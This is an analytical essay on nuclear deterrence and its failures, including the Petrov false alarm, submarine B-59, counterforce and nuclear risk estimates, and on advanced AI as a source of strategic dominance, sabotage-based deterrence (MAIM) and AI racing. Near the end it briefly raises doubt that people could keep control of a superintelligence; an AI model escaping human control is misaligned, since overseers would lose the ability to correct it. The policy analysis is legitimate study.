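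Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, tested the stability-instability paradox on three rivalries. For each, they mathematically combined other pairs of states into an artificial pair whose record of conflict resembled the real pair's before both sides had nuclear weapons. They then compared how much the real and artificial pairs fought afterwards. India and Pakistan fought more than their artificial pair, but China and India did not, and neither did the United States and North Korea, though the data ended in 2010, only four years after North Korea's first test. The study gives the paradox limited support, mostly where a weaker state cares more about the dispute.

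### The Ussuri, Kargil and May 2025

The fighting on the Ussuri River began on 2 March 1969, when Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet border patrol and killed about 30 men. Bailo and Goldsmith note that China and the Soviet Union had little conflict while only the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and more after China acquired them, as the paradox predicts. But the two countries had fallen out around 1960, and that quarrel could explain both China's determination to build its own bomb and the later fighting. China also did not feel safe from nuclear war, and its leaders left Beijing in October 1969 because they feared a Soviet strike.

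Kargil fits the paradox better. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, shortly after India. The following winter its troops secretly occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. CISAC's *Conditional restraint* recounts how India spent weeks retaking them, with soldiers climbing cliffs and fighting hand to hand. India used aircraft and heavy reinforcements but did not cross the line. In July Pakistan agreed under American pressure to withdraw.

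Scholars disagree about whether nuclear weapons encouraged Pakistan to launch the Kargil operation in 1999. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* argues that they did not, although the operation came only a year after Pakistan's nuclear tests. Pakistani officers had considered similar operations before, and many wanted revenge for India's seizure of the Siachen Glacier in 1984. S. Paul Kapur, who thinks the bomb did embolden Pakistan, cites former prime minister Benazir Bhutto as saying that Pakistan saw its nuclear capability as a deterrent to war. Bailo and Goldsmith reply that wanting a deterrent is different from being emboldened, and that Bhutto was not in power in 1999.

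India's restraint is just as contested. *Restraining Kargil* (Gerchicoff, 2013) considers nuclear deterrence the most convincing reason why there was no full-scale war, while the CISAC study argues that Kargil is not a case of nuclear deterrence at all. V. P. Malik, then the Indian army chief, said that political leaders held back to win international support. Sumit Ganguly doubts this, because the Indian public was angry, an election was near and the government had few qualms about using force. India could have been both deterred by nuclear weapons and seeking international support. *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella*, a study of Indian and Pakistani views of the conflict by Tellis, Fair and Medby, found that even nuclear weapons might not do much to reduce the rivalry.

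In May 2025 India, the stronger state, made the first open attack. Gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and over the next three days the two countries fought with aircraft, missiles and drones. India hit several Pakistani air bases, one of them close to the army's headquarters, before a ceasefire on 10 May. *The Scourge of War* (2026), a review essay, calls this the most direct combat between the two countries in half a century. Far fewer soldiers died than at Kargil, but the strikes reached well beyond Kashmir.

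India had also sent troops across the Line of Control in 2016 and bombed a site in Pakistan proper in 2019, so each response went further than the last. Precision weapons may have made this easier, because India could punish Pakistan without sending in an army that might threaten Pakistan's survival. Nuclear weapons did not stop these attacks, and each attack that ends safely may make the next government more confident that it can strike too.

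Yet India and Pakistan fought large wars in 1947, 1965 and 1971, the last of which split Pakistan in two. They have not fought a war on that scale since both acquired nuclear weapons. Mueller's account of contented victors cannot explain the change. American diplomacy may explain some of it, since the United States pressed for restraint in most of these crises, but it did so in large part because it feared nuclear war.

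### Nuclear threats over Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen in its history. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. The United States and its allies did not send troops or enforce a no-fly zone. President Biden said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be the Third World War.

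Biden had already ruled out sending troops in December 2021, before these threats. Russia's arsenal probably deterred him more than anything Putin said about it, as Waltz would have predicted.

Russia's threats did much less to stop the supply of weapons to Ukraine. The United States and its allies withheld rocket artillery, then tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles, but later supplied them all. According to *The Scourge of War*, the Biden administration let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia only in its last weeks in office, and Britain gave the same permission for British missiles. Russia responded by loosening its stated conditions for nuclear use and firing a new missile, without a nuclear warhead, at Dnipro. Fear of escalation seems to have delayed this aid rather than prevented it, though small stocks and training time caused some of the delay.

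The threats failed most clearly against Ukraine itself. In September 2022 Putin declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia and promised to defend them by every available means. Ukrainian troops retook the town of Lyman the next day and later went on to Kherson and Kursk despite the threats. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged bombers that Russia could use to deliver nuclear weapons. Ukraine was already fighting for its existence, so the threat of a wider war gave it little reason to stop. This agrees with Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that nuclear weapons do little to help a state take things from others.

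The most dangerous moment may have come in September 2022, after the Russian defeat in north-eastern Ukraine. *The Scourge of War* reports that American intelligence agencies believed Putin was seriously considering tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and usually smaller yields than those meant for cities. The United States privately warned of catastrophic consequences, and China and India publicly signalled disapproval. Such weapons would also have done little against a dispersed army. Any of these reasons could have kept Putin from using them, but he may never have come close to doing so.

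Western nuclear weapons did not deter Russia's invasion of Ukraine, since Ukraine belonged to no alliance and had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s. But up to early 2026, Russia had not openly attacked the bases and railways in Poland through which much of Ukraine's aid passed, although doing so would have helped its army. Polish officials blamed Russia for sabotage, and Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025. The stability-instability paradox predicts roughly this pattern, though NATO's conventional strength gave Russia another reason to be cautious.

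Neither nuclear threats nor conventional defences ended the war in Ukraine quickly. An article in Military Strategy Magazine had suggested that states trying to avoid nuclear weapons might end up in a long conventional war, and limits on Western support probably helped prolong this one.

The war also allows a rare comparison between similar opponents with and without nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies bombed Serbia in 1999 and Libya in 2011, and the United States led the invasion of Iraq in 2003. None of the three targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons. After its failure at Kyiv, the Russian army looked much weaker than NATO had expected, but the allies still refused to fight it. Public weariness after Iraq and Afghanistan was part of the reason, but they would very likely have been less careful with a Russia that had the same army and no nuclear weapons.

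## How nuclear deterrence can fail, and whether rarer but worse war is a gain

Fear of nuclear retaliation probably helped keep the United States out of a war with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia. But it restrains only leaders who understand their situation and control their own forces. Deterrence can fail if a warning system gives a false alarm, or if an officer acts without orders in a crisis. It can also fail if one side thinks it could destroy most of the other's weapons in a first strike.

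### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge there, checking warnings from satellites that watched American missile fields. The system reported one launch, then four more.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the probable cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite on watch was almost 32,000 kilometres up and viewed Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana at a grazing angle, which normally kept stray sunlight out of its sensors. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the base and the satellite lined up. High clouds over Malmstrom probably reflected sunlight into the sensors, and the computer classified the glare as missile exhaust.

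The alarm came as the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Soviet ground radars also showed no sign of an attack, according to Russia Matters. He reported a false alarm, and later believed that investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for equipment that the military had rushed into service.

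Popular accounts probably exaggerate when they credit Petrov with saving the world. He more likely prevented an alert than a war. The computer sent alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed this one. According to Chatham House, the next step could have been a preliminary command, readying forces to receive a launch order. The Soviet Union had also organised its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, so its commanders would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. The alert would still have been dangerous, because American forces might have noticed it and responded with one of their own.

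His reasoning could also mislead another officer. It would be strange for a country to start an all-out war with only five missiles, but it might plausibly use five to attack a few command posts.

### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft surrounded one of them, B-59. Its batteries were nearly empty, the temperature inside was 45 to 50 degrees Celsius, and men were fainting in the bad air. The Americans dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. They had announced this procedure, but the notice apparently never reached the crew.

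*We Will Sink Them All, But We Will Not Disgrace Our Navy* gives one account of what followed, by Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board. He recalls that after about four hours the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper. Savitsky could not reach the General Staff and thought war might already have begun, so he ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. He then calmed down, consulted the political officer and the brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, and decided to surface.

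Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different account in a 2012 interview with the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington. In his version, B-59 had already surfaced when American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights on, firing their cannon. Savitsky believed he was under attack and called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, realised that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

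Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw what happened on the tower, and Ketov was not on the submarine. Arkhipov did see it, but in his only known public statement, in 1997, he avoided the question of the nuclear torpedo and left out his own part. He said only that a captain in that position could have dived by instinct and concluded that he was at war. Many retellings describe a vote of three officers that Arkhipov blocked, but neither Orlov nor Ketov mentions one.

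In both accounts, a captain who was out of contact with Moscow wanted to prepare a nuclear weapon because he thought a war might have started. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both trying to avoid war that day, but neither controlled what happened on B-59. No one can know how Kennedy would have responded to a nuclear explosion among American ships.

Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" depends on the danger of losing control, so Arms Control Wonk (2017) describes that danger as a feature of deterrence. Governments can reduce the risk of accidents, but if they eliminated it, they could no longer use it to deter limited attacks.

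Estimates of the overall risk depend heavily on how close such incidents came to war. If ten comparable incidents had each carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would have been 40 per cent. If each had carried a 0.1 per cent chance, it would have been 1 per cent.

### When striking first looks better

A leader who fears an attack has to choose between striking first and risking being struck. Let *a* be the losses a state expects if it strikes first, *b* its losses if the other side does, and *s* the chance, as its leaders see it, that the other side will strike. Striking first costs *a*. Waiting costs *b* with probability *s*, and otherwise nothing. Striking looks better when

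*s* > *a*/*b*.

Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of damage if it were struck first. If the enemy could still retaliate with almost everything it has, the country might suffer 98 units by striking first, so its leader would have to be more than 98 per cent sure of an attack before a first strike made sense. If a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons, the country might suffer only 20 units. Its leader would then need to be just over 20 per cent sure, and a misread military exercise could create that much suspicion.

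Low thresholds also increase suspicion. If each government knows that the other would attack on seeing a 20 per cent chance of being attacked, each has more reason to expect an attack, and each can work out that the other does too.

A high threshold gives less protection against a false alarm, because a convincing report of incoming missiles can make an attack seem almost certain. If leaders have weapons that can survive a first strike, they can wait to see whether any warheads explode and still be able to retaliate.

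Kroenig calls this calculation a false dilemma because it allows only two choices, while leaders in a crisis have many others, such as sending submarines to sea, dispersing bombers or telephoning the other side. These options are a good reason to think deliberate pre-emption is unlikely, but they are less reassuring for a state that has no reliable submarines and keeps most of its missiles in known places.

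### Accurate missiles and missile defence

Counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's weapons, reduce the retaliation a country would face for striking first. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, argue that such attacks have become much easier. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had too many weapons, on too many kinds of launcher, for the missiles of the time to destroy them all. Missiles have since become far more accurate, sensors have improved and arsenals have shrunk.

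A small gain in accuracy can greatly reduce the number of missile silos that survive an attack. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 350 silos. If each warhead has a 60 per cent chance of destroying its target, about 56 silos survive. If the chance is 90 per cent, only three or four survive.

In 2006 Lieber and Press modelled an American first strike on Russia with the methods Cold War analysts had used to show that such a strike must fail. In their model, it could now succeed. But they assumed a surprise attack in peacetime, and accepted that a strike on Russian forces on alert would probably fail. In a crisis, when a government would be most tempted to strike first, Russia's forces would probably be on alert.

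China is more exposed to an American attack. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* estimates that even if China filled its new silo fields with armed missiles, only two or three would survive. China usually keeps one of its six missile submarines at sea, and these are much noisier than American or Russian ones. Its mobile missiles have the best chance of surviving, but even with those on high alert, an American strike in the 2030s might leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads.

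Thirty warheads could still destroy many American cities, which is why missile defence matters. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11, which would be almost useless against a full Russian attack. With three times as many interceptors it could engage 33, enough in theory to cover the warheads China had left after a first strike. The United States may build such a shield to defend against North Korea, but to China it would look like preparation for a first strike. China has objected on similar grounds to Golden Dome, the American plan for a much larger missile defence system.

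### Destroying nuclear forces without nuclear weapons

Governments can also attack nuclear forces with conventional weapons. In June 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers, a third of the total, using years of intelligence work and drones smuggled into the country. CSIS reports that Iran's first two waves of retaliation included 150 ballistic missiles and the next waves only tens. The same month, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with drones launched from trucks. It claimed to have struck about 40 aircraft, though American officials estimated about half that number.

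Leaders may find such attacks easier to order than nuclear ones, especially if a conventional war is already under way. But destroying only a third of the launchers would be a disastrous result against nuclear missiles. Lieber and Press also reject the claim that conventional weapons can now destroy a nuclear arsenal on their own. The largest American conventional bomb has the power of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, while the smallest American nuclear weapon has the power of about 300 tons. A conventional bomb has to hit a hardened silo directly to destroy it, and jamming or bad weather can make it miss.

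CSIS thinks it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit its advantage over China. The United States would have to keep perhaps half its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia. Its cruise missiles cannot reach silos deep inside China, and it might not control the air well enough to hunt mobile launchers.

NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists' further claim that even a vulnerable arsenal deters. An attacker who is 90 per cent sure of destroying every enemy weapon still has a 10 per cent chance of losing its cities. In the calculation above, that lowers the expected loss from striking first to 10, which looks tempting in a crisis. Optimists doubt that any leader would take the gamble, and the Cuban missile crisis supports them. In 1962 the United States had many times more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union,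 but Kennedy did not try to disarm it with a first strike.

The greater danger may come from how the weaker side protects itself. China would gain little from an all-out first strike, because the United States could still retaliate. But China could prepare to launch as soon as it detected an attack, which would make a false alarm like Petrov's much more dangerous. It could also let local commanders fire if they lost contact with the capital, which would put more officers in Savitsky's position.

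A weaker state may also use nuclear weapons deliberately because it is losing a conventional war. Lieber and Press argue that a leader who expects defeat to bring prison or death may fire a few to force a ceasefire. NATO had much the same plan for a Soviet invasion. As protection, Lieber and Press recommend improving America's ability to destroy enemy nuclear weapons (counterforce), but concede this is no solution, since many countries could make their weapons harder to destroy. Better counterforce would also give those countries another reason to prepare for a quick launch.

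### The end of New START and China's build-up

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the American and Russian long-range nuclear arsenals. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's forces. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. The two governments reached no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

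Both countries can now add stored warheads to missiles they already have, which is much quicker than building new ones. Losing inspections may matter as much as losing limits, because planners who cannot check the other side's forces tend to assume the worst.

China never belonged to the treaty. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected China to increase its deliverable warheads from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and cited an American defence department projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. In December 2025 the department put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

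Some analysts think China wants nuclear superiority. CSIS finds Chinese writings more consistent with wanting a force that can survive a first strike, though silos are a poor way to get one. Either way, the United States may feel it needs enough weapons to deter China and Russia together. If it builds them, China's force becomes easier to destroy, and China has another reason to expand it.

Shrinking an arsenal can make it more vulnerable, because an attacker has fewer targets to destroy. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, advise the United States against reducing its arsenal. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, argues that a small arsenal should deter as well as a large one, and that people who expect wars to continue should want deep cuts even if it doesn't. If cuts doubled the chance of a nuclear war but reduced its likely deaths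 from a billion to 100 million, expected deaths would still fall by four-fifths.

### The risk over several decades

Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, argues that if nothing changes, nuclear war is only a matter of time. He thinks the yearly risk is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. If the risk is *p* every year, the chance of at least one war in *T* years is

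1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

A 1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war gives a 55 per cent chance of war over 80 years. The table compares this with two other yearly rates and shows how likely the 81 years without nuclear war since 1945 would be under each.

| Yearly risk | Chance of war in 80 years | Chance of war in 500 years | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 39% | 92% |
| 1% | 55% | 99% | 44% |
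| 3.6% | 95% | Almost 100% | 5% |

At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 81 quiet years rule out only yearly risks above about 3.6 per cent. The record is compatible with a yearly risk of 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, so it cannot settle whether deterrence is safe or the world has been lucky.

Rendall's claim that nuclear war is inevitable depends on the annual risk staying above some minimum. If the risk started at 1 per cent a year and halved every 20 years, the chance of nuclear war ever happening would be only about 25 per cent. Rendall accepts that political change could reduce the danger, but sees little sign that governments are working towards such change. Johns Hopkins APL cautions that any projection of nuclear risk a decade or more ahead is suspect, because the world keeps changing.

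The risk could also rise. Denemark (2018), in *Nuclear War in the Rivalry Phase of the Modern World-System*, reviews several theories in which general wars come in long cycles of leadership and rivalry. The theories use different mechanisms, but in all of them the most dangerous years fall between 2030 and 2050. These dates are weak forecasts because they rest on very few past cycles. Denemark also argues, more usefully, that nuclear weapons do not remove the rivalries that lead to major wars. Those rivalries may be stronger in some decades than others, and the 81 years since 1945 may not have included the worst.

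### Comparing the death tolls

Suppose that without nuclear weapons a conventional general war would kill 50 million people every 50 years, an average of a million a year. A nuclear war that killed a billion would have to happen less than once every 1,000 years to cause fewer deaths on average.

Estimates of deaths from nuclear war vary widely. In a 2022 modelling study in *Nature Food*, Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States, Russia and their allies would kill 360 million people directly, and that more than five billion could starve within two years because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion. Most of these deaths depend on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. A team at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, found in 2018 that a smaller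 war in South Asia would send up much less soot than earlier studies had assumed.

| Deaths in a nuclear war | Must come less than once in | Highest acceptable yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 years | 1% |
| 360 million | 360 years | 0.28% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| 5 billion | 5,000 years | 0.02% |

Most of the table's assumptions favour nuclear weapons. Of the general wars on Levy's list, which occur about every 50 years, only the Second World War killed 50 million people. The table also assumes that nuclear weapons prevent every conventional general war. If they prevent only half, the acceptable risks are half as large.

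On the other hand, many nuclear wars might stay small. If the yearly risk of any nuclear war is 1 per cent but only one in ten would kill a billion people, the yearly risk of a billion-death war is 0.1 per cent, which is the break-even rate. In a 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while people with strong records in forecasting tournaments gave 1 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, these are yearly risks of about 0.24 and 0.05 per cent. These estimates are close enough to the break-even rate that the comparison could go either way for a war that kills a billion people, but it goes clearly against the bomb if Xia and colleagues are right about famine.

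Counting deaths also leaves out lasting damage. Rendall answers the argument that deterrence protected the West from tyranny. He argues that Soviet rule over the United States might have lasted a few decades, while a large nuclear war could damage life on Earth permanently.

### Why the bomb stayed

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* explains why governments still have nuclear weapons. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed in 1945 about whether the bomb threatened humanity. Many scientists wanted international control, but Truman was only half convinced and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built alliances and armed forces around the weapons, which made them hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which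 a technology is easiest to control before people know, or agree on, what harm it will do.

The belief that nuclear weapons made major war rarer reduced the pressure to get rid of them. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent, a president who serves eight years has a 96 per cent chance of leaving office without one. The benefits of deterrence come now, while most of the expected deaths fall on later generations, who will face the same choice. The author expects a similar pattern with climate engineering and possibly with AI.

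Voters don't seem to make this calculation deliberately. Rendall cites surveys from 2018 in which Americans put the chance that a nuclear attack would affect them in their lifetimes at almost 50 per cent. Yet in mid-2022, months after Russia invaded Ukraine, they named inflation as the country's most serious problem. In the 1980s people told researchers that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, or that they could do nothing about it.

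Ordinary rivalry may explain as much as lock-in does, since a government has an obvious reason to keep its bombs while its enemies have them. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, when it no longer expected to need them. Governments have found it much easier to reduce their arsenals than to give them up, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000.

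Defenders of deterrence reply that abolishing nuclear weapons would not bring back the pre-1945 world. Schelling argued late in life that disarmed states would still know how to build nuclear weapons and would race to do so in a serious crisis. The first to succeed could use a few bombs against rivals that had none. A conventional general war might also turn nuclear before it ended, as the Second World War did. If so, the comparison of death tolls overstates what the world would gain from disarmament.

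Rendall thinks disarmament could work under an international government strong enough to enforce it, but accepts that states put their sovereignty first. In the meantime, he wants governments to look for forms of deterrence that would limit the risk and extent of a nuclear winter. People who think deterrence is the best available protection could support this too, provided the remaining weapons could survive a first strike.

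## Advanced AI as a source of dominance: claims of peace and risks of preventive attack

Nuclear weapons deter because no great power has found a way to escape retaliation. Some people expect one to come from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economic and military power at least as much as an industrial revolution. They usually have in mind superintelligence, a system far better than people at almost every intellectual task. The owner of such a system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

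There are two arguments that advanced AI could bring peace. The first is that one country or alliance could get so far ahead that nobody could fight it. The second is that rivals could keep anyone from getting that far by threatening to wreck any project that comes close.

### Peace through dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for dominance in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay of June 2024. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, collect similar statements from other writers. The argument has five steps:

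1. AI systems take over AI research, so progress speeds up and a small lead grows into a large one.
2. The leader's systems design new weapons and defences, and automated factories build them in huge numbers.
3. These reduce the damage that rivals could do in retaliation, even with nuclear weapons, to a level the leader can bear.
4. The leader stops rival AI projects, by threat or by force, so nobody can catch up.
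5. Rivals give in because fighting is hopeless.

Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and imagined robot factories building thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He wanted the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clearly going to win. They would accept limits on who could build superintelligence, and in return the United States would share the technology's peaceful benefits and stay out of their affairs. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies might turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage, perhaps an "eternal 1991".

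American officials also talk about winning the AI race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which defines AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent people in every intellectual field. In its AI Action Plan of 2025, the Trump administration called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. In November 2026 President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using the initials of "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). In these statements, the officials do not explain how winning would prevent a war, and a government may want the lead for economic growth or cyber defence without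 expecting to disarm anyone.

The claim that a small lead in AI will grow is doubtful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI capability as numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so being first is not enough to dominate. Followers can narrow the gap by training their own models on the leader's outputs (distillation) or by stealing the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where the top level would stop the best-funded government hackers.

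A lead in software also has to become a lead in weapons. Somebody must still build and test the drones or interceptors that an AI system designs, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Nuclear retaliation is even harder to overcome, because a defence that stopped 99 per cent of 1,000 warheads would still let ten through. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage much as Aschenbrenner's argument requires, but says it is not at all clear that such an advantage will be possible.

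Even a real advantage would bring peace only if the leader chose not to attack and its rivals did not act first. Aschenbrenner's deal also depends on a country keeping its promise not to interfere when nobody could punish it for breaking that promise. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. They expect rivals to take the same view of any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead.

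Finally, the winner would have to control its own AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Peace through the threat of sabotage

Wang had earlier helped to write the main argument for peace without a winner. In March 2025 he, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They described a situation they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. Their reasoning is roughly this:

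1. A state fears that a rival will build superintelligence first and either dominate everyone or lose control of it.
2. The state can watch the rival's project closely enough to recognise a bid for monopoly.
3. It can sabotage the project, at first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary with missiles aimed at data centres or power plants.
4. The rival knows this and cannot reliably protect its project.
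5. The rival therefore does not make the bid.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large data centres are so exposed to sabotage. To make this situation safer, they wanted governments to tell one another how they would escalate, and companies to build large data centres far from cities.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND soon criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A government retaliates after a nuclear attack, but under MAIM it would have to attack because of what it thinks a rival's computers will soon be able to do, which is closer to bombing an unfinished reactor.

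### Whether sabotage would deter

Large data centres are easy to find because they use enormous amounts of power and show up in satellite images, but it is much harder to tell what is running inside. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that buildings and chips are poor guides to progress, since a better algorithm can produce a sudden advance without more of either. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended MAIM later that year as the best available option. Weak security at AI companies supports Hendrycks and Khoja's case, because a foreign intelligence service can probably learn a lot from hacked computers and recruited employees. But a service with that much access might also copy the model, which would give its government less reason to attack.

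MAIM also needs a line that both sides recognise. Hendrycks and his co-authors were most worried about AI systems improving AI with little human help. Companies already use AI in their research and could gradually hand over more of the work, so there may be no obvious day when they cross the line. An earlier line would give rivals more time to react, but it would also forbid ordinary commercial work.

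Suppose a state would lose 100 units if a rival gained a monopoly on advanced AI, and expects to lose 20 by sabotaging the rival, including the danger of retaliation. If sabotage works nine times in ten, it looks worthwhile once the state thinks there is more than a 22 per cent chance that the rival is seeking a monopoly.

Suppose that the rival makes a bid in one year out of ten. The state's spies notice 80 per cent of real bids, but they also raise a false alarm in 20 per cent of the other years. After an alarm, the chance that the bid is real is only 31 per cent. That is high enough to make sabotage look worthwhile, yet more than two-thirds of the attacks would hit a project that was not a bid for monopoly. If sabotage worked only half the time, the state would have to be more than 40 per cent sure that the bid was real before attacking. It would then hold back after an alarm, and a real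 bid could go ahead.

Better sabotage therefore makes the threat more believable and a mistaken attack more likely. Better information helps with both problems. If the false-alarm rate fell to 5 per cent, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to 64 per cent.

Past sabotage has usually delayed a programme without ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage or a military strike could stop work at a data centre almost at once. But a company can keep copies of a model elsewhere, and by 2023 Google had trained one of its Gemini models across several data centres. Spreading the work makes training slower and more complicated, though a government that expected an attack might accept that. The attacker would then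 have to find and hit many sites, perhaps repeatedly.

It is also unclear whether sabotage would stay short of war. The victim might never notice a cyberattack that corrupted a training run, and an unnoticed attack could not serve as a warning. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. The United States and the Soviet Union each held back from attacking even China's early nuclear programme.

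Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would also require both sides to accept being vulnerable to attack. The superpowers accepted this during the Cold War largely because they had no choice. A country whose economy relied on AI would have strong reasons to harden, hide and defend its data centres. Each improvement would weaken its rival's threat, and the rival might prefer to attack while it still could. MAIM therefore explains why a government might attack an AI project better than it explains why the threat of attack would be enough.

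### How likely a preventive attack is

AI could be unusually likely to create the conditions for preventive war. Power might shift too fast for the leader to compensate its rivals during the transition. The lead might also be secret, since a company may have a much stronger model than any it has released, and its government cannot prove this to a rival without giving away something useful. Rivals would find it hard to check the leader's promises about how it would use its power.

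A rival would still be unsure about many things. Patell and Guest list three: whether AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage at all, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. If a Chinese leader thought each had an even chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the probability of all three would be one in eight, or 12.5 per cent, which is below the 22 per cent threshold in the sabotage example. The leader might also expect to catch up later, which would be another reason to wait.

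In a July 2025 article, *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*, Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND argue that before launching a preventive attack, a government would have to believe that AI was about to cause a large and lasting shift in power, and that force could stop it without unacceptable consequences. They doubt that leaders will be that confident. Patell and Guest place Burdette and colleagues at the low end of the range of opinion on the risk of preventive conflict over AI, and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

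The American atomic monopoly partly supports Burdette and colleagues, since it did not lead to a preventive war, but American planners had doubted that they could win one. Cyber sabotage would also be much easier to decide on than nuclear war. A government that would never start a war to stop an AI project might still try to disrupt it, and the other side might not see the attack as limited.

### The case against racing

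People who want their country to race usually fear that a rival will win if it does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The first column below shows their numbers. In the second, they lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect its dangers. The last two columns show further changes to their numbers.

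| Result for one country | Racing as its supporters see it | Mutual race more dangerous | Mutual race worse than losing | Racing alone also dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice | Race | Race | Race only if the rival does not | Race only if the rival does |

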